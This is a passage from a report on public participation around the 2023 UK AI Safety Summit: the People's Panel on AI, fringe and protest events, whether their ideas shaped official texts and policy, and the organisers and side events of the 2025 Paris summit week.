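7. Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that would protect trade secrets but allow disclosure when something went wrong.

These vary a good deal in how much they would change. The employer levy and the flight recorder are specific enough for a civil servant to cost or a company to object to, while the sixth is closer to a statement of values. Members were blunter in discussion. Some asked why Britain was not planning binding law like the European Union's, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" AI Fringe included that discussion in its report, but the published list does not explicitly call for binding law.

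The facilitators' longer summary of findings set some limits on the use of AI. According to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, AI should not widen social divisions, abuse personal data or use profiling that undermines equality. It also should not replace human contact where that is best for society, or take over from judges and jurors.

### What eleven people can and cannot show

The panel was too small to measure British public opinion. If seven of its 11 members had favoured a new AI law, the true share of the public in favour could have been anywhere between roughly 35 and 85 per cent, even if the panel had been a perfectly random sample. There is also almost a one-in-three chance that a random group of 11 will include nobody who holds a view shared by one adult in ten. Stratifying by age or region reduces this problem only for opinions that closely follow age or region.

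The members were not a perfectly random sample, either. They had signed up to a list of people willing to take part in this kind of exercise, then volunteered to spend most of a working week on AI. The organisers balanced the panel by familiarity with AI, but the selection criteria they described did not include opinions of it. People who distrusted experts or found the subject boring were less likely to take part.

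If a panel of 11 people with ordinary jobs can question a government official about AI policy after a few days, the subject is not too technical for at least some of the public. Panel members can also explain their views, which people answering a survey with fixed answers usually cannot. The organisers mostly kept to claims like these. They acknowledged in the Fringe's report that no group could speak for the entire public and that the members did not agree on everything.

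It is harder to know how far the setting shaped the conclusions. The members raised social media, employment, disinformation and AI safety on the introductory Zoom call, before they had heard any Fringe speakers, so their later recommendations on work and social media addiction did not come only from their time at the British Library. But three of the seven recommendations ask for citizens to have a role in governing AI, which was not on Davies's list of those first concerns. The members had spent the week with an organisation that campaigns for such a role. They may have absorbed its view, or decided from experience that panels were worthwhile. A second panel with different organisers and speakers would have helped to separate these explanations.

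A larger group would have helped too. An American assembly on AI brought together 40 randomly selected people online over eight days, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Forty is still far too few for an opinion poll, but the result depends less on whether one or two persuasive people happen to be in the group.

### What members and organisers said had changed

Tennison and Davies wrote that fear was the main emotion among members at the start, and that they became more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do. A facilitator quoted in the Fringe's report thought that a number of them left with fewer fears and more confidence to challenge bad uses of AI. This change is plausible, but members' feelings at the start were more mixed than the essay suggests. When the organisers asked members on the Zoom call to describe their feelings in one word, the answers included "frightened",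 "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "potential" and "intrigued".

One member, Janet Wiegold, described the week as exhausting and said several of the group called it life-changing. They had woken at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day. At one session, someone told them that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology. Wiegold answered that the panel could still ask what value it had and whether society wanted it.

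Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, who was in the audience, said the presentation was the most important event for him to attend that week, because not enough had been heard "from the people" in the debate. The independent evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the team's energy, but did so on the Thursday, before the panel had produced any recommendations.

Most of these accounts come from people who ran, funded or advised the panel, or from members who enjoyed it. The organisers also had a reason to present it as a success, because they wanted others to commission more. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* argues for adding similar panels to future summits and conferences. The group argued that a panel costs little compared with an event's total budget, but gave neither figure.

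### What happened to the recommendations

The fifth recommendation, to keep the panel going, had the quickest result. The organisers had not planned for the group to continue, but most members wanted it to. They met monthly on Zoom, and Connected by Data committed staff time until the end of March 2024, according to its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7*. Two members, Janet Wiegold and Sharif Hassan, presented the recommendations on 6 December 2023 at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, where the panel had a half-hour slot near the start of the day (techUK, 2023). Wiegold also spoke at a school conference in Truro, and other members joined a workshop on technology in education.

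Examples of other people using the recommendations are harder to find. The civil society section of the Fringe's report quotes the second recommendation, but Connected by Data contributed to that section and the Ada Lovelace Institute edited it, so the quotation came from the panel's own supporters. The environmental charity Global Action Plan mentioned the panel in its write-up of an event on AI and climate change. Davies welcomed the mention and asked readers to report any other examples.

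The 2023 panel led to more work of the same kind. In 2024 a research programme called Public Voices in AI commissioned Connected by Data to run a six-person advisory panel, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. Three of its members, Margaret, Sharif and Adam, share names with members of the 2023 panel, so some people probably served on both. In November 2024 the new panel gave DSIT officials its opinion of early designs for the government's new digital centre. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* reports that the panel's advice also led researchers to publish findings as a web comic. These effects came from the later panel and have little to do with the seven recommendations.

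The government has since arranged its own panel, the *People's Panel on Digital ID*. The similar name is weak evidence that the AI panel inspired it, because governments had already used the method widely. Connected by Data cited an OECD count of around 700 recent citizens' assemblies. The Edinburgh Futures Institute has published a call for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain, which is close to what the AI panel asked for in 2023.

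### Protest events outside the Fringe programme

The open letter sent to the prime minister in protest at the exclusion of workers and affected communities had more than 100 signatures. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the social enterprise Promising Trouble, spent the summer with other campaigners trying to widen the summit's scope, but by early October they could see that they had failed. Promising Trouble therefore organised the AI and Society Forum for people working for equity and justice without the support of a big institution (Coldicutt, 2023, *AI Safety is a Social Problem*). It took place on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection, a museum a short walk from the British Library.

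Tickets for the AI and Society Forum were free, and Promising Trouble reserved batches for different groups, including campaigners, academics, funders and businesses. According to the registration page, the aim was to make room for people under-represented at the week's other events, including the summit and the AI Fringe. *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023) reports that about 150 people came and that 40 contributors spoke in 18 sessions on subjects such as borders, policing, education and labour organising. Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, visited for a separate conversation in the afternoon.

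Mary Towers of the TUC told the forum that employers were already using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff, and that agreements between unions and employers were the best way to control it. Abeba Birhane, an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, argued that talk of human extinction had no scientific basis and helped AI companies avoid responsibility for present harms. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, Birhane's audits examined one of those harms and found that bigger datasets contained more hateful content, although many developers assumed that the good and bad material in a very large dataset would balance out.

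The forum was also an unconference, where attendees decided much of the programme. In a 45-minute session, Connected by Data asked people to design a different summit. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) records the results. The organisers started with 12 problems from a parliamentary committee's report, including bias, privacy and existential risk, and added a few of their own. Participants found the list too concerned with things instead of people and suggested more. They voted to develop five themes, none of them from the committee's list: people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and "regulatory capture" (companies gaining control over the rules that apply to them). One group wanted computing power to become a basic utility, and another wanted a treaty on regulatory standards. When Freeguard asked for a five-word message to Bletchley Park, one reply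 was "I don't feel represented there".

The Citizens, a not-for-profit journalism organisation, took a more confrontational approach. It led a coalition that broadcast the People's AI Summit online on Monday 30 October. The public could watch on YouTube or Twitter, and journalists could register to ask questions. The speakers included the computer scientist Deb Raji, the lawyer Cori Crider, the actor Alex Winter and Gale Anne Hurd, producer of *The Terminator*. The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit* also advertised an online campaign aimed at people in and around Bletchley Park, with AI-generated adverts accusing the prime minister of letting technology companies set the agenda.

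The coalition wanted governments to break up AI monopolies, to put privacy and safety first in regulation, and to police discrimination by AI systems. It also wanted the large platforms to take emergency measures against election disinformation, according to The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023). One of its main complaints was that companies would report to world leaders on their own voluntary promises. Carsten Jung, an economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research, compared this with the self-regulation of banks. The group also pointed out that the competition and data protection regulators were missing from the summit, according to Context's *Britain's AI Summit*.

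### Events beside Bletchley Park

Some outside organisers did not think the summit focused too much on future risks. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw attention to threats to human survival, held two public events with Conjecture, a company working on how to control advanced AI. The speakers at the first, on 10 October at Conway Hall in London, included the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the Conservative MP Robert Buckland, according to the Observatory.

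The second took place on the afternoon before the summit at Wilton Hall, next door to Bletchley Park. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and a leading writer on the control of AI, gave the main talk. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, replied, and a panel followed that included the physicist Max Tegmark and a senior Dutch government official. In its announcement, *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, London Futurists asked whether petty politics or "virtue signalling" would distract the delegates from the most important issues. Entry was free, and the organisers streamed the event and expected some summit participants to attend in person. The protest group PauseAI (2023) says it demonstrated at Bletchley Park on the summit's first day for an immediate ban on creating superintelligent AI.

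MKAI, a network that promotes inclusive and ethical AI, held its own "People's Summit" in Bletchley that same day, with Milton Keynes College. It aimed to bring different groups together for an urgent discussion of ethics and safety. The announcement, Medilink Midlands' *Inclusive MKAI Global AI Ethics and Safety* (2023), listed risks to "brand reputation" alongside risks to human rights. People could attend in person or online and post comments throughout the day, and many of the comments were about bias and how to enforce regulation. But most of the advertised speakers were professionals in business, data or ethics, from organisations such as Sony, Accenture and the University of Oxford. The "Voice of the People" panel in MKAI's (2023) posted programme consisted of the head of an AI auditing charity, a lawyer at Standard Chartered bank, a policy analyst from the drug company GSK and a professor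 who worked on technical standards.

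## Did anything said in London reach Bletchley Park?

Points raised at the government's own preparatory events reached official texts, though usually in a vaguer form, but there is no comparable sign that anything from the AI Fringe did. The Chair's Summary credits the four organisations behind the official October events and does not name the Fringe. However, some people took part in both the Fringe and the summit, and the Fringe's organisers later recognised some of their concerns in British AI policy.

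### The Road to the Summit

The UK government called its preparatory programme the Road to the Summit. It counted 24 events in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened. These included the four official October events, a roundtable for chief executives, and meetings with venture capital firms and think tanks. The government also named the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution (BSI) as partners. Ministers attended most of the events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part.

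The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, more than five weeks before the first of the four official events. Three explicitly mentioned frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe AI could do good around the world. Participants could therefore suggest topics under these objectives, but they had little chance of changing the objectives.

Ministers also cited the programme when asked about people they had not invited. On 9 November the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, why the summit had excluded the creative industries. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan replied that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody, and that ministers had held several roundtables with the creative industries on the Road to the Summit. She did not mention anything that delegates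 had discussed or decided as a result of the roundtables. The code of practice she mentioned, which the government was working on with the creative and AI sectors, was separate from the summit.

### The British Academy's roundtable

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a private roundtable with DSIT, the government's technology department, on 12 October. Officials met experts in the social sciences, humanities and arts to discuss how AI could serve the public good. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), the Academy's short note of the discussion, does not name the experts or attribute any remark to an individual.

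The purpose was "to feed into planning in the run-up to the Summit". The note also says the government was consulting widely because the summit would focus on frontier AI and it wanted other important issues to be discussed too. This does not make clear whether those discussions would happen at Bletchley Park or elsewhere.

The experts were uneasy about the summit's emphasis. They warned that if policymakers concentrated on speculative, long-term dangers, the public might think nobody was dealing with the present ones and become more afraid of AI. They recalled the backlash against genetically modified organisms, which they blamed partly on poor public engagement. They wanted the government to find out what people hoped to get from AI, perhaps better social housing or a better food system, and to base policy on that.

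The experts also thought regulators would need the expertise and powers to respond to AI much faster than the several years Britain had taken to develop its online harms bill. Only a few companies could afford to train large language models, so they wanted regulation to take account of possible monopolies. They asked for a clear policy to protect the creative industries, including on copyright, and for money and time for social scientists to study the unexpected effects of AI.

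Several of these points appear in the government's summary 19 days later. Both texts mention financial crime, disinformation about armed conflicts and the dangers of monopoly power, and both call for social scientists to help. The roundtable is a likely but not certain source, because the UK Government merged the results of all its events without attributing points to any of them.

The government's summary includes examples the experts gave at the roundtable but leaves out their criticism of the summit's emphasis. The government wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the frontier risks on the agenda and had raised additional ones. Most of the examples are also missing from the declaration, which contains nothing about financial crime, monopolies or social scientists.

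The Academy was also a partner of the AI Fringe. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, it held a free public panel with University College London on AI and good work. According to the British Academy, the speakers came from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Publishers Association, the accountancy firm PwC and the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The earlier roundtable was closed to the public, but the Academy's experts had met the responsible department there while there was still time to plan the summit.

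### What the government said it had heard

Donelan wrote at the start of the summary that the views in it had "helped shape the conversation on AI safety" and the discussions at Bletchley Park. Those discussions had not yet begun, so she can only have meant the preparations for them. The summary does not identify any agenda item or draft sentence that officials changed after an event.

It also has a long caveat, in which the government explained that a point might have been made by many participants or by only one. The events had not tested whether participants agreed, and nobody had to give evidence for a claim. The government had left some views out, and including a view did not mean endorsing it.

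This was a fair warning, but it also made the summary a weak means of influence. An official who read it would have known that somebody was worried about monopolies, but not whether it was one professor or half the people consulted. Ministers could take up the points they liked and ignore the rest without contradicting any agreed position.

The best argument that the London events influenced the summit concerns scientific evidence. The government said a key theme of the events was the need for a clearer picture of AI's risks, and suggested that Britain was well placed to lead an assessment of the worldwide evidence. Two days later, countries at the summit agreed to support such an assessment, a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government also wrote in the Chair's Summary that people had identified the problem of incomplete understanding "before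 and during the Summit".

This connects a theme of the preparatory events with one of the summit's main results. But the British government wrote both documents and also proposed the report. It can hardly have had the idea, found a chair and won other countries' support in two days, so it probably already had the plan. It either drew on the earlier events when making the plan or emphasised the comments that supported it. A record of when officials first proposed the report would help to show which happened.

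### The order of dates

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 September | The government published the summit's objectives |
| 12 October | The British Academy held its roundtable |
| 16 October | Date on a draft of the declaration |
| 25 October | Officials' target for agreeing the final wording |
| 30 October | The AI Fringe opened |
| 31 October | Date of the government's summary of its 24 events |
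| 1 November | The summit opened and the government published the declaration |
| 2 November | The government published the Chair's Summary |
| 3 November | The People's Panel presented its recommendations and the Fringe closed |

The Fringe had only two days before the declaration came out. Britain published it on the summit's opening day (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). For a Fringe session to change the text, someone would have had to take a proposal to British officials on the Monday or Tuesday, and those officials would have had to reopen the wording with 27 other countries and the European Union.

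The Fringe could more realistically have influenced the Chair's Summary, which came out a day later, after three full days of Fringe sessions. But the summary's main purpose was to report what delegates had said at the summit. The People's Panel presented its recommendations the day after the summary came out, when both texts were already public.

### Three themes in three texts

People outside the summit repeatedly asked for action on present harms, a role for the public in decisions about AI, and binding rules for companies. The three official texts treat these subjects differently:

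| Theme | Government's summary of its events | Bletchley Declaration | Chair's Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Participants worried about bias, disinformation, fraud and jobs | Countries recognised several of these problems, but set an agenda about frontier AI | Participants wanted to tackle current harms as urgently as frontier risks |
| Public participation | Participants wanted the government to hear public views | Countries wanted to work with companies, civil society and academia, with no specific role for citizens | Participants wanted these same groups to keep working together |
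| Binding rules | Participants supported flexible regulation based on outcomes | Countries favoured "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and created no legal duties | Several participants said voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis |

Of the concerns raised in London, those about present harms got the furthest. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has a paragraph on human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all issues the countries called "critically important". But they limited their joint agenda to identifying the risks of frontier AI and making policies to deal with them, and left the other problems to existing international bodies and initiatives.

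The countries had welcomed "the recognition that" the protection of human rights, fairness and bias mitigation, among other things, needed attention. Donelan made this sound like a firmer commitment in the Commons the following week, when she said they had "agreed on" these matters.

The declaration gives public participation less weight than the first text did. People at the government's events had suggested that citizen engagement was central to understanding how AI affects society. The declaration makes a general commitment to inclusive dialogue, but its list of groups that should work together omits members of the public. A charity or a university may speak for some of them, but the People's Panel wanted the public to have a place in decision-making.

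Of the three texts, the Chair's Summary, which describes the summit itself, goes furthest on binding rules. It includes suggestions that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing and that developers might sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it. In its summary of the earlier events, the government reported support for its own approach of regulating outcomes instead of particular technologies, and a warning that complicated rules would help large technology companies at the expense of small ones. If the ideas in the Chair's Summary had come from those events, one would expect to find them in the government's summary too.

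### Why similar wording proves little

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes from the eight roundtables held on the first day, 1 November, shows that delegates at Bletchley Park raised all three themes, though they could have thought of them independently.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a discussion of how frontier AI would affect society. Its participants concluded that existing systems already threatened democracy, human rights and equality. They wanted governments to bring a wide range of citizens, including young people, into bodies such as advisory boards. A group of scientists chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, also wanted to hear from the public. Donelan chaired a roundtable on what companies should do, where participants said company safety policies were only a baseline and governments would still need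 to set standards and regulate.

So when the Chair's Summary resembles something from the Fringe, the delegates are the more obvious source. They may have picked up some of their ideas from outside events, but many of them had worked on bias, elections or regulation for years and already knew that people were worried.

The notes from Schaake's roundtable also record the delegates' idea of putting citizens on advisory boards. The inclusion section of the next day's Chair's Summary mentions governments, businesses, civil society and academia, but not this idea. Proposals from the Fringe, made outside the summit, had even less chance of being included.

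### People who took part in both

People could also have carried ideas from the Fringe to the summit, since several had a role at both. Donelan spoke at the Fringe on the Monday and chaired a summit roundtable on the Wednesday. Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, came from the Partnership on AI, one of the Fringe's 24 partners. Participants in Finlay's roundtable said it was important to address existing as well as emerging risks, a view that would have fitted easily into the Fringe's programme. But the Partnership on AI, as a research and advocacy group, would have had its own views on the subject whether or not it supported the Fringe.

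Donelan also told the Fringe audience that Bengio would speak to them later in the week. The government then put Bengio in charge of the State of the Science report. He was already an adviser to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and one of the best-known researchers in the field, so an appearance at the Fringe is very unlikely to have affected the appointment. But it gave people outside the summit a chance to hear from someone who would influence the next one.

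The two programmes overlapped more formally at a BSI event in Milton Keynes, close to Bletchley Park, on 26 October. BSI ran it in partnership with DSIT and the AI Fringe, and the technology minister Paul Scully spoke, as BSI's *Minister calls for more collaboration to accelerate AI adoption* describes. Other speakers included Angie Ma, a co-founder of Faculty, which sponsored the Fringe. Scully said the government looked forward to discussing "these themes" at the summit the following week.

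This is the closest connection between the Fringe and the government's own preparations, but the event took place a day after the target date for finalising the declaration's wording. BSI's announcement quoted from Scully's speech in advance, so those remarks cannot have been a response to what he heard there. He may have taken something away from the other sessions, but the announcement mentions no report or recommendation for him to pass on.

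After the summit, information flowed the other way. The People's Panel watched a recording of the closing session in which, Connected by Data noted, working groups reported their conclusions. Delegates who came to the Fringe on Friday, its last day, could tell the audience what had happened at Bletchley Park, but it was too late to take the audience's views back to the summit.

The small dinner on Thursday evening for people who had attended the summit or the Fringe may have been more useful for the future. Neff met Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society and the computer scientist Deb Raji there. They discussed progress and plans, and agreed that both events showed how much work remained. Conversations like this can influence policy months later, through a phone call or a joint paper, with almost no public record. This makes an effect from the Fringe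 difficult to rule out, but the lack of evidence is also a reason not to claim one.

### Did the Fringe affect later British policy?

The government's AI white paper of March 2023 set out five general principles for existing regulators to apply. A 12-week consultation followed, and the government published its response on 6 February 2024. In their report, the AI Fringe organisers welcomed the response's coverage of issues raised at their event.

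That report came too late to affect the response. NISO's *Newly Released White Paper from Responsible AI UK* (2024) reproduces a 26 February announcement of the report's publication, 20 days after the government published its response. Officials could still have watched the recordings, attended sessions or talked to the speakers in November.

Donelan gave some support to the idea that summit week affected the policy. When MPs asked her on 13 December 2023 when the response would appear, she said that information gathered at the summit, and "the conversations that we had", had helped to inform it (transcript, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Those conversations may have included some at the Fringe, where she had spoken, but she did not mention the Fringe.

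The UK Government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), similarly lists the consultation, the summit's achievements and "themes from our engagement ahead of the Summit" as sources. The last phrase most naturally refers to the government's own 24 events. Like the Chair's Summary, the response acknowledges this programme but does not link any decision to a particular event.

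Some of the subjects that pleased the Fringe's organisers were in the policy from the start. The original white paper, published seven months before the Fringe opened, included fairness among its principles. More distinctive proposals are a better test of influence. The People's Panel had suggested a tax on employers to pay for retraining and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. Civil society groups had asked the government to consult immediately on a bill about AI at work. The response's executive summary includes none of these proposals among its measures.

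The government did announce £10 million to improve regulators' ability to deal with AI. Both the companies and the charities at the Fringe had said that regulators needed more resources, but this may not have been the reason for the funding, because the parliamentary committee had also been pressing ministers on the subject. It had recommended a review of gaps in regulators' powers, and in December its members asked whether regulators would get extra support. Donelan and her most senior official, Sarah Munby, replied that the department was already discussing this with the regulators.

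The same problem arises with binding rules. The response sets out a case for future legal requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which is a step towards what civil society groups wanted. But they had asked for comprehensive legislation, and the government said it would legislate only when it was confident that this was right. Labour was also calling for binding regulation of these companies, and Donelan had told MPs within a week of the Fringe that Britain would have to legislate eventually.

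In one case the policy clearly came before the Fringe. Four regulators discussed their existing plan for an AI and Digital Hub to advise companies developing new products. The February response presents the hub as a pilot scheme, but its inclusion there is not evidence that the government adopted an idea from the Fringe.

In *After the Summit*, Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, reviewed the summit a month after it ended (Hawes and Hall, 2023). They praised the "really impressive range" of events outside it, including the Fringe, but could only "hope" that somebody was recording the ideas from those events and would use them in future work. This suggests that they knew of no arrangement for doing so, although Hall was well placed to know of one because she had taken part in a Royal Society working group on cooperation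 between Britain and India, and the United Nations had invited her to join its new advisory body on AI.

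## Who organised, funded and attended the events of the Paris summit week?

The French state ran the two days of official meetings at the Grand Palais. Other organisations ran most of the events elsewhere in Paris between 6 and 11 February 2025, and usually had to find their own funding and venues. In London it had been fairly easy to tell the government's programme from the AI Fringe, but it was harder in Paris because France included a science conference, a weekend of art and a business fair in the official week. Some of the summit's planners also held senior posts at places that hosted other events.

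### From the science days to the leaders' plenary

France called the six days AI Action Week. This outline follows the French Foreign Ministry's programme and the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*:

| Date | Part of the week | Place | Who ran it | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February | Science days | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | The institute, within the official programme | Researchers, students, companies, officials |
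| 8–9 February | Cultural weekend | Around Paris | Various venues, in a culture ministry programme | The public |
| 10 February | Forum | Grand Palais | The state | Invited guests |
| 11 February | Leaders' plenary | Grand Palais | The state | Leaders and invited guests |
| 11 February | Business Day | Station F | Four business organisations, with state support | People with a separate invitation |
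| 11 February | Side events | Around Paris | Mainly third parties | Varied by event |
| Evenings | Receptions, dinners, parties | Around Paris | Mainly third parties | Mainly invited guests |

The science days had the highest reported attendance of these events, with more than 3,800 people, according to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, the group of engineering schools that hosted the conference on its campus. Students, teachers and entrepreneurs attended as well as researchers. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, helped open the conference, and three ministers took part. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference on the same two days, according to the OECD's calendar, so people interested in AI safety had to choose between them.

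France advertised the cultural weekend as the part of the week open to the public. Visitors could see works artists had made with AI and hear debates about copyright and the future of museums.

On 10 February the forum held talks, round tables and displays at the Grand Palais. The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that brings governments, companies and charities together on global problems, ran part of the programme. It had called for AI projects in the public interest and received 770 submissions from 111 countries. An international committee chose 50 to exhibit, including a tool to help blind people read and another to screen for cervical cancer. That evening Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for other leaders and a few prominent people in AI.

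The state also ran some of the events "in the margins" of the summit, outside the Grand Palais. On 11 February, a forum on sustainable AI at the Hôtel de Roquelaure, home of the ministry for the ecological transition, launched an international coalition on the subject. *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), the press kit, sets out the coalition's aims. The government also planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would practise handling an attack involving AI.

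The European Union helped fund the two days at the Grand Palais through its Digital Europe Programme. The French press kit mentions this contribution but does not give the amount, or what France itself spent.

### The Business Day

Four organisations ran the Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus: Bpifrance, the state investment bank; France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors; Numeum, a trade body for digital companies; and Station F itself. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate supported them, as La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced. A dozen French and European trade associations and about ten international partners were also due to take part.

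La French Tech, the government's office for promoting start-ups, called the Business Day an integral part of the official programme but did not say whether the ministry's support included money. The day was therefore organised jointly, with private associations doing much of the work within the host's programme.

The organisers planned company stands, talks on how AI would affect particular industries, sessions for investors, and meetings where start-ups could look for customers. According to Numeum, one session, on AI for French industry, featured its president, Véronique Torner, and Patrick Martin, president of the employers' federation Medef. Companies with space at Station F added their own activities. *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F* (Varza, 2025) lists masterclasses from Google, presentations by ten start-ups for the cloud company OVHcloud, and a 20-minute conversation and an all-day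 stand from the data company Snowflake.

Roxanne Varza, the summit's envoy for innovation and culture, had a part in planning it and was also the director of Station F, which hosted its main business event. Her double role is not evidence of favouritism, since the campus was an obvious choice for a meeting of start-ups and investors.

France Digitale expected over 2,000 people, including founders, executives and investors. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that thousands had taken part. Admission required a specific invitation, and an invitation to the Grand Palais did not automatically grant entry.

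### How many side events were there?

The Foreign Ministry counted more than 100 events alongside the summit on 11 February, including the Business Day. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, reported at least 70 side events.

The official list was a PDF on the French presidency's website. Ludditus' *The biggest European IA conference nobody cares about*, a post on a personal blog hostile to the summit, gives a count of its entries: 13 events on trust in AI, 11 on AI in the public interest, nine on global governance, five on work, three on culture, and 32 that covered several themes. One of these 73 took place in Cannes later that week, leaving 72, which fits Renaissance Numérique's figure. The ministry may have reached its higher total by adding evening events or individual Business Day sessions, which had separate application routes under the AI Action Summit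 charter.

The blogger named only some of the organisers, so a full count by type is not possible. Other organisers announced their official status themselves. For example, Fehlinger (2025), in *Project Liberty Institute to Host Official Side Event at AI Action Summit*, advertised a meeting on responsible investment, and Paris IAS's *Insights Surrounding the Future Use and Consequence of AI in Practice* announced a workshop with Carnegie Mellon University. Together, the blog and these announcements identify the main organisers of 15 events:

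| Type of main organiser | Events | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society groups and think tanks | 5 | Renaissance Numérique and partners; CeSIA with Sorbonne University; Public AI Network; Project Liberty Institute with VentureESG; Atlantic Council |
| Companies | 4 | Clifford Chance with the AI Fringe; Porsche Consulting; London Stock Exchange Group with Eurasia Group; OpenAI with Hugging Face and H Company |
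| Universities and research institutes | 3 | Paris IAS with Carnegie Mellon; Inria; INNOV8 Research Center with the École normale supérieure |
| UN bodies | 2 | UNESCO; a UNESCO working group on access to information |
| French government | 1 | Ministry of Armed Forces |

This is about a fifth of the list, and it is not a random sample. Well-known organisers and those who published an announcement in English are easier to find, so the true shares could be quite different. Official recognition clearly covered very different kinds of event. UNESCO planned a discussion of ethics and governance, according to Orbicom's *Unesco AI ACTION SUMMIT* (2025), while the event listed for OpenAI, Hugging Face and H Company appears to have been a party.

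### A civil society morning at a law firm

About 100 experts met on the morning of 11 February to discuss how charities and campaign groups could have more say in the international governance of AI. Renaissance Numérique organised the meeting with six other groups: Avaaz, Connected by Data, Digihumanism, The Future Society, Wikimedia France and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The law firm Racine Avocats supported the meeting and hosted it at its offices. Charles Bouffier, a partner at the firm and a member of Renaissance Numérique, gave some of the opening remarks.

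The programme in Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* ran from nine until noon. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society presented the results of a pre-summit consultation that gathered submissions from more than 11,000 citizens and expert organisations. Sarah Andrew of Avaaz described how AI had harmed people, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI explained how to assess risk management at large AI companies. Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke about the role of African civil society.

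The audience then had about an hour to contribute. Tim Davies, who had helped run the People's Panel in London, and Karine Caunes of Digihumanism moderated the discussion. They asked what had stopped civil society from taking part in earlier international talks, whether Paris had been better, and what single wish each person would make. People could also answer online.

The organisers intended to turn the answers into a "wish list" for the press and the hosts of the next summit, but they had not published it by 14 February. Renaissance Numérique also presented a call to action, signed by more than 80 experts, with three proposals for involving civil society. Nearly everyone involved was a professional in the field, and ordinary citizens were represented mainly through the consultation results.

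Renaissance Numérique held a second event that evening with the think tank Impact AI, at another law firm, August Debouzy. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that countries had agreed at Bletchley Park to support. Panellists from Microsoft, the Partnership on AI, the OECD and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then discussed what AI evaluators could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and genome editing.

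The day before, the law firm Hogan Lovells had hosted a discussion for privacy professionals about the EU's requirement that companies give their staff sufficient training in AI, and one of the firm's partners moderated. Law firms were useful hosts for groups with little money, since organisers of official side events had to pay all the costs and could not charge for entry. The firms also stood to gain, because a partner who opens or chairs a discussion of AI regulation may meet companies that need advice on it.

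### Two meetings in the university world

CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, held its event with Sorbonne University from 10:30am to 12:30pm on the same day. It was about how governments' AI safety institutes could supply evidence for policy. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* listed Britain's institute as a participant. France's equivalent, INESIA, and the EU's AI Office were also on the programme, though their participation was subject to change.

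This was one of the more specialised meetings of the week, and the announcement mentions no sponsor or planned report. It was valuable because it put government testers in front of people who study AI governance. Safety took up only a small part of the official programme but got more time at the side events. In an interview published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn described the growing depth and diversity of safety research as a key theme of the side events.

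The Public AI Network organised the Public AI Congress, held at the École normale supérieure from 1pm to 2:30pm. The network is a collaboration of seven bodies, including Chatham House, Aspen Digital and the Internet Archive's European foundation. "Public AI" here means systems and computing facilities that serve the common good, including ones built by government laboratories or libraries.

Most speakers at ENS's *Public AI Congress* came from institutions that already build public AI systems or fund the software behind them, including AI Sweden, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. They were to describe what had worked and then join a round table on their shared problems. People had to apply to attend, and the organisers said they would send approved applicants the location, although ENS listed the room and time on its website.

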